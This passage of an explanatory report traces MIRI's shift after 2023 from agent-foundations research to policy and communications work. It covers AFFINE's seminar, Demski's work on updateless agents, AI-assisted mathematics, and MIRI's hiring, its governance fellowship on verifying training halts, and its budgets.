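The planned home was the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports MIRI, on behalf of several former members of the team, but received relatively small amounts. The researchers continued to apply for money separately. AFFINE's organisers had found it hard to turn a group of independent theorists into an organisation, since the team had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. One commenter thought they should not try, because individuals pursuing their own ideas were likely to do better.

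Demski managed reasonably well on his own. In January 2026, he reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026) that he had found grants and donations to cover 2025 and 2026 and was looking for money for 2027. In spring 2025, he taught four people through a part-time research programme, and two of them became co-authors of his paper on trust.

In that paper Demski and colleagues concentrate on updateless agents, which choose at the start the best policy for every piece of news they might receive. An ordinary agent instead reconsiders its plans whenever it gets news, which can set it against its own future self. For example, someone who needs a loan would like to be sure of repaying it, but may prefer to keep the money once they have it. An agent that foresees this kind of conflict has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent's later self judges by the same standard as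 its earlier self, so the agent has less reason to rewrite itself.

The first paper treated self-modification as a special action whose effects are known and certain. In a second, *Communication & Trust*, Demski treated every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking, as climbing a ladder carries some risk of a blow to the head. He called this an incremental improvement. He placed most of his hope for 2026 in *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by his former colleague Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI had hired in 2017.

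In the meantime, AFFINE served as a training ground. It invited applications for a seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, near Prague, with food and lodging paid for. About thirty people attended, and the mentors included Demski and Kosoy. *AFFINE A Retrospective* (2026) describes a month of talks, whiteboards and increasingly strange variants of chess. There were too few good mentors, so the organisers built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to one another.

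AFFINE's organisers believed that most AI safety training pushes newcomers towards small problems that they can finish within a few months. They wanted people to spend the month trying to understand the whole problem instead. At first the participants still thought they would be judged on their output, and halfway through, the organisers paused the programme to tell them to worry less about it. MIRI's workshops, which were partly job trials, had aimed for results within days. AFFINE had no jobs to offer, so it could let people think at a whiteboard without having to produce results.

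A month later, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar. The organisers gave the ratings little weight and admitted that they could not measure whether participants had learned to think freely about the problem, which was what they cared about most.

AFFINE was still short of money. That summer it requested enough to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they planned a second seminar for January 2027. They also hoped for a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub that could support several research organisations. Their to-do list included studying MIRI's old workshops.

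Demski now works for AFFINE as a research scientist and also takes on fellows through MATS. His requirements, set out in MATS's *Abram Demski*, resemble MIRI's of ten years earlier. Fellows must be able to read and write proofs and know some probability and decision theory. He thinks a candidate's suitability is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone with great depth in only one could still be suitable, but a pure philosopher would struggle to evaluate proofs, and a pure mathematician might not see which theorems were worth proving. Muehlhauser had run into the problem with mathematicians in 2014, when those who merely enjoyed the logic contributed little.

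### AI as a mathematician

The strongest new consideration since the team left MIRI is that AI can now do a great deal of mathematics. The AFFINE organisers discuss this in their retrospective, quoting Demski as saying that one of Anthropic's models was "over some sort of tipping point" for him. He felt he could keep making progress in a way he couldn't before.

They concluded that theoretical work by people had become more valuable. AI improves fastest on precisely stated problems whose solutions a computer or a proof can check. The central problems of alignment are not yet in that form, and researchers find it very hard to judge an AI's reasoning when they could not do that reasoning themselves. Progress would therefore depend on people who could find the right questions and make them precise.

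MIRI's history gives this argument some support. Yudkowsky and Soares had both thought that most of the work was figuring out what to prove. In 2013 MIRI had to persuade mathematicians to do the proving. AI could now do much of that on request, and a few people good at figuring out what to prove could get through far more problems than MIRI's team ever did.

The advantage may not last. An AI that can prove hard theorems may soon learn to choose good definitions as well, and progress would then be limited by people's ability to check its choices. MIRI said it ended the programme because powerful AI would arrive before the theory was ready. Faster mathematics alone does not solve that problem, because the same systems also speed up AI development. They would improve the theory's chances of being ready in time only if they helped more with the foundations of alignment than with building stronger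 AI, and AI companies have put far more effort into building stronger AI.

The organisers made their case in the summer of 2026, a few months before AI systems proved a series of famous open problems. Those proofs bear out their view of what AI does best. No former member of the Agent Foundations team appears to have published a reassessment since.

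## Hiring for policy and communication since 2023

By the time the Agent Foundations team left in June 2024, MIRI had spent about a year hiring for other work. When Bourgon succeeded Soares as chief executive in October 2023, Soares wrote in MIRI's announcement that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the political openings that wider awareness of AI had since created. MIRI had also made two senior hires. Lisa Thiergart managed its research, and Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI described as a former engineering manager at Google, managed communications.

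### Why MIRI changed course

Bourgon explained the new strategy in January 2024. Until 2023, MIRI's leaders had more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement to stop dangerous AI projects. Nobody had made much progress on a technical solution, but they thought an agreement would be even harder to reach. In 2023 they became less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about politics.

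They thought most alignment researchers were working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty, or on approaches that assumed it would not arise. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and the models made it seem more plausible that a dangerous system would need few new algorithmic ideas. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when human-level AI would arrive. The median answer was nine years, although one researcher said 52.

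Meanwhile, the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to new large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on TIME's site for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

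All this was good evidence that people in power would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would act. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

The update set three objectives, in this order:

1. **Policy.** MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of reckless or malicious hands. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.
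2. **Communications.** MIRI would explain its view of the situation to a broad audience, chiefly in support of the policy work.
3. **Research.** MIRI would continue some technical alignment research and add research that supported the other two objectives.

Bourgon expected policy and communications to come ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) later called them the institute's top priority, without qualification.

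One of the people who had helped with the update disagreed with it in a footnote. MIRI gave only the name Lisa, but the only Lisa among the people Bourgon thanked is Thiergart, who managed MIRI's own research. Thiergart supported a short push on communications and policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. Thiergart wanted more staff for empirical research that would serve regulation, for example by working out what safety standards should measure. Thiergart also thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and expected little regulation within one to three years.

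A reader of the update on LessWrong objected to its pessimism. The reader estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for an ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. The reader concluded that the field needed more people who thought differently, and that its failures so far were weak evidence about the problem.

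MIRI's own history makes this a strong objection. The institute chose researchers whose research taste was close to its own, so their lack of success might be better evidence about that taste than about alignment. MIRI could answer that it had also followed other groups' work and found it inadequate, but it judged that work by the same taste.

Another reader suggested trying a proper training programme before giving up, since students routinely spend five or six years on a bachelor's and a master's degree. MIRI's summer fellowship had lasted three weeks at most, and its 2018 internships had lasted ten weeks. But if the median forecast in MIRI's poll was right, the first graduates of such a programme would have had only three or four years left to work.

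### The two new teams

Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024 to do research in support of AI policy. MIRI's careers page that year, *Career Opportunities*, listed the team's first openings as a researcher and a technical writer. The team was close to what Thiergart had asked for in the footnote, though much smaller than MIRI's research staff had once been.

MIRI's account of its members shows a wider range of backgrounds than the earlier teams had. Peter Barnett, a physicist, had joined MIRI to work on technical alignment on the small team that Vivek Hebbar helped hire. Aaron Scher had a psychology degree and had managed research teams in a training programme for newcomers to alignment. David Abecassis had been lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics and then studied competition between the United States and China. All three, and Thiergart, had been through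 the MATS programme, where Thiergart was Abecassis's mentor. MIRI had to run its own workshops in 2013 to see people at work, but by 2023 MATS was doing much of that for it.

The team mainly studies how countries could check that others were keeping to a halt. It drafted an international agreement with Soares and Yudkowsky, and took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI. Thiergart left after two years at MIRI. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, Thiergart now directs a task force that helps American AI laboratories prepare for a very high level of security. This fits the interest, mentioned in the footnote, in influencing companies directly. MIRI also advertised for a manager in *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*. A shortage of managers had limited its hiring of engineers in 2019.

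The communications team took longer to produce anything visible. A member of the team said that 2024 had looked quiet from outside largely because MIRI was busy making the change. Much of its effort went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Yudkowsky, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025. By the end of that year, MIRI had about seven full-time people in communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

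### What MIRI asked of applicants

In December 2025 MIRI announced that it hoped to hire two to eight more communications staff within three months. It listed seven overlapping roles: a manager for the website and existing accounts, a social media manager, someone to build contacts with journalists, an analyst to find out which explanations worked, someone to find new channels, a staff writer and a managing editor. MIRI wanted mostly self-directed people, each with one or two specialities. It expected to pay most of them $80,000–160,000 a year, and invited anyone with the stature of a national media figure to get in touch even if they were worth $500,000.

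By the summer of 2026 MIRI was also advertising for a policy adviser in Washington, paying $100,000–300,000. The adviser would brief government offices, comment on draft laws and turn MIRI's proposals into legislation. MIRI was especially interested in people with a strong record in government or policy advocacy, and did not require much previous involvement with AI safety.

These notices look very different from MIRI's earlier recruiting. In 2014, for example, MIRI told mathematicians who wanted a research job to apply for a workshop instead.

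| | Mathematicians, 2013–14 | Engineers, 2018 | Policy and communications staff, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Logic and proof | Programming, often in Haskell | Policy research, writing, briefing officials, dealing with the media |
| Background | Mathematics or a related field, often with a doctorate | Software; no doctorate or research experience needed | Government or advocacy preferred for policy advisers; no degree needed |
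| Proof of ability | Contributions at a workshop | Quiz, interviews, paid task, AIRCS workshop | Past work; for some governance researchers, an eight-week fellowship |
| Place of work | Berkeley | Berkeley | Washington for policy advisers, Berkeley for governance researchers, anywhere for communications staff |

MIRI had become much more flexible about location and formal background, but it still wanted people who shared its aims. Engineers in 2017 had to show value alignment, and policy advisers in 2026 had to know the book's argument well enough to decide whether they wanted to push hard for it. MIRI also still wanted people who could work independently. It asked for advisers who "get things done without someone constantly looking over your shoulder", much as Shlegeris had selected programmers who needed little direction.

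Someone advising officials may not need much technical knowledge. Another employer in Washington with a similar mission said in Mediabistro's *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor* that it did not want technical AI safety experience, because people who cared about the mission could learn the technical side quickly. MIRI's governance researchers do need technical knowledge, and MIRI wanted them on site in Berkeley, according to its *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025).

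The communications drive seems to have gone roughly to plan. MIRI's staff list from the spring of 2026 shows ten people with communications titles, not counting Soares and Yudkowsky. That is up from about five a few months earlier, so about five people had probably joined, although some of the ten may work part time. According to MIRI's staff profiles *Mitchell Howe* and *Donald Gauvreau*, the analyst who follows public understanding of AI used to teach high-school English, and the new manager of the website and accounts had been an editor, a teacher and an evaluator of AI output for Google.

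The most striking recruit was Brian Abeyta, MIRI's senior policy adviser. According to MIRI's *Brian Abeyta*, he had been director for Pakistan at the White House National Security Council and had worked on nonproliferation for two decades, beginning with efforts to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. He has direct experience of how governments restrict and inspect a dangerous technology, which is what MIRI wants them to do with AI.

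### The fellowship of 2026

When recruiting governance researchers, MIRI returned to its old practice of watching people work before hiring them. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered fellows $1,200 a week for eight weeks of full-time research. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley choosing a project and the other seven working on it under the team's guidance, remotely if they liked. One of the programme's main aims was to find full-time hires. Applicants needed research or policy experience, deep concern about existential risk and the ability to work alone for long stretches.

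The suggested projects illustrate the team's daily work. Training a large AI model requires thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data. If a treaty allowed companies to run existing models but not to train larger ones, inspectors would have to distinguish running from training, perhaps by a chip's power use or other physical signals, even if the operator was trying to disguise the training. One project was to identify which signals would be hardest to fake.

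In another project, a fellow would work out how secure and practical it would be to group chips into small pods and sharply limit how much data each pod exchanges with the outside. The chips could still do useful work inside a pod, but nobody could easily join many pods into one big machine for training. Other projects covered legal and historical topics, such as which powers a US president could use to halt AI development and how countries that distrusted each other had built confidence in past arms-control treaties.

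The eight-week fellowship let MIRI observe candidates for much longer than the week Soares spent at his workshop in 2013, at a cost of $9,600 per person in stipends. Because the fellows worked on their own projects, MIRI could also see whether they were as independent as it wanted. Applicants could read the team's published research to decide whether it interested them, which engineers who applied in 2018 could not do.

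The fellowship ran in the summer of 2026. MIRI wrote afterwards that it did not plan another in the near future, and posted its reading lists and research advice for others entering the field. In its experience, promising people had spent a good deal of time on the subject before joining a fellowship or internship. MIRI did not say how many fellows it took or how many it hired, so there is no way yet to compare the fellowship's yield with that of the workshops.

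### Money for the new posts

MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its 2020 peak. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, though spending could exceed $10 million if it grew quickly. It planned about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which was now mostly on governance. New staff accounted for $0.6–1 million of the total. Producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

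In December 2025 MIRI could not say whether it would hire one or two more people for communications or many more, partly because its funding was uncertain. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, enough for two years. That month's fundraiser closed just over half of the gap. Small donors gave more than two-thirds of their $1.8 million in the last week of the year. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155, but the returning donors, many of whom had presumably first given to MIRI when it was a research institute, gave 62 per cent of the money.

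In June 2026 MIRI announced the gifts from Moskovitz and an anonymous donor, which totaled $12.9 million. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled its reserves, enough for more than three years at the budgeted rate of spending. MIRI said it could now be much more confident about making new hires.

MIRI was still looking for a policy adviser that summer, with no closing date for applications, but its communications openings had closed. Its writers and analysts also started a news channel called AI StopWatch. Growth in the second half of 2026 seems to have been modest for an organisation with that much money. This is consistent with 2016 and 2017, when MIRI also found it harder to hire the people it wanted than to pay them.

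### What remains of alignment research

Judging by the spring staff list, about three people still do in-house alignment research at MIRI: Eisenstat, Fallenstein and Max Harms. If MIRI divided its $2.1 million research payroll evenly among them and the six others working on governance or data, alignment would cost about $700,000 a year, less than a tenth of the budget. In early 2020, MIRI had expected to employ 20 researchers.

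Fallenstein, one of MIRI's first two recruits of March 2014, was still there twelve years later. Of the eleven researchers MIRI hired between 2014 and 2017, only Fallenstein, Eisenstat and Soares, now its president, remained on the list. None of the engineers MIRI had announced hiring from 2017 onwards was on it.

### Whether researchers could do policy work

When MIRI announced the change, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed it but said that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that influencing policy might take quite different skills. Another reader asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in politics at all.

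The first reader's doubt mostly doesn't apply to the researchers, because the staff list shows that MIRI largely replaced them instead of retraining them, although Barnett moved from alignment to governance. That worked, but MIRI lost people it had spent years finding. The doubt applies better to the leaders, who stayed. Bourgon, the engineer who used to organise workshops, now speaks to politicians, and in late 2025 he testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. One forum reader thought he came across as grounded and reasonable on a political podcast, and hoped he would nudge Yudkowsky towards the same style, since the TIME article had not seemed professional enough.

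A harsher critic wrote during the 2025 fundraiser that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI reacted to disagreement with anger or contempt. The critic thought this made people worse at research and would be an even more serious problem now that MIRI depended on persuading others. The critic later admitted to misremembering important details of some of the exchanges, so the account is weak evidence of how people at MIRI behaved. Such reactions would still be a more serious problem for an organisation that depends on persuasion.

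Sabien, replying as an employee, cited the book as evidence that MIRI could succeed at something it had never done before. The book does show that MIRI can get attention, but that was never its aim, and reviewers were sharply divided. MIRI reported that members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but said it was not yet clear how much this would lead to action. US law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so MIRI relies on other organisations for part of the advocacy.

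Such a definite message also carries a risk. One reader of the 2024 update worried that if alignment research seemed to progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A MIRI employee answered that its case did not rest only on how hard alignment is, and that it would be dishonest to leave out a claim its staff believed and that mattered so much to their conclusions. The answer is reasonable, but MIRI's staff did not all agree on how hard alignment is. In the same discussion, someone from MIRI said some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.
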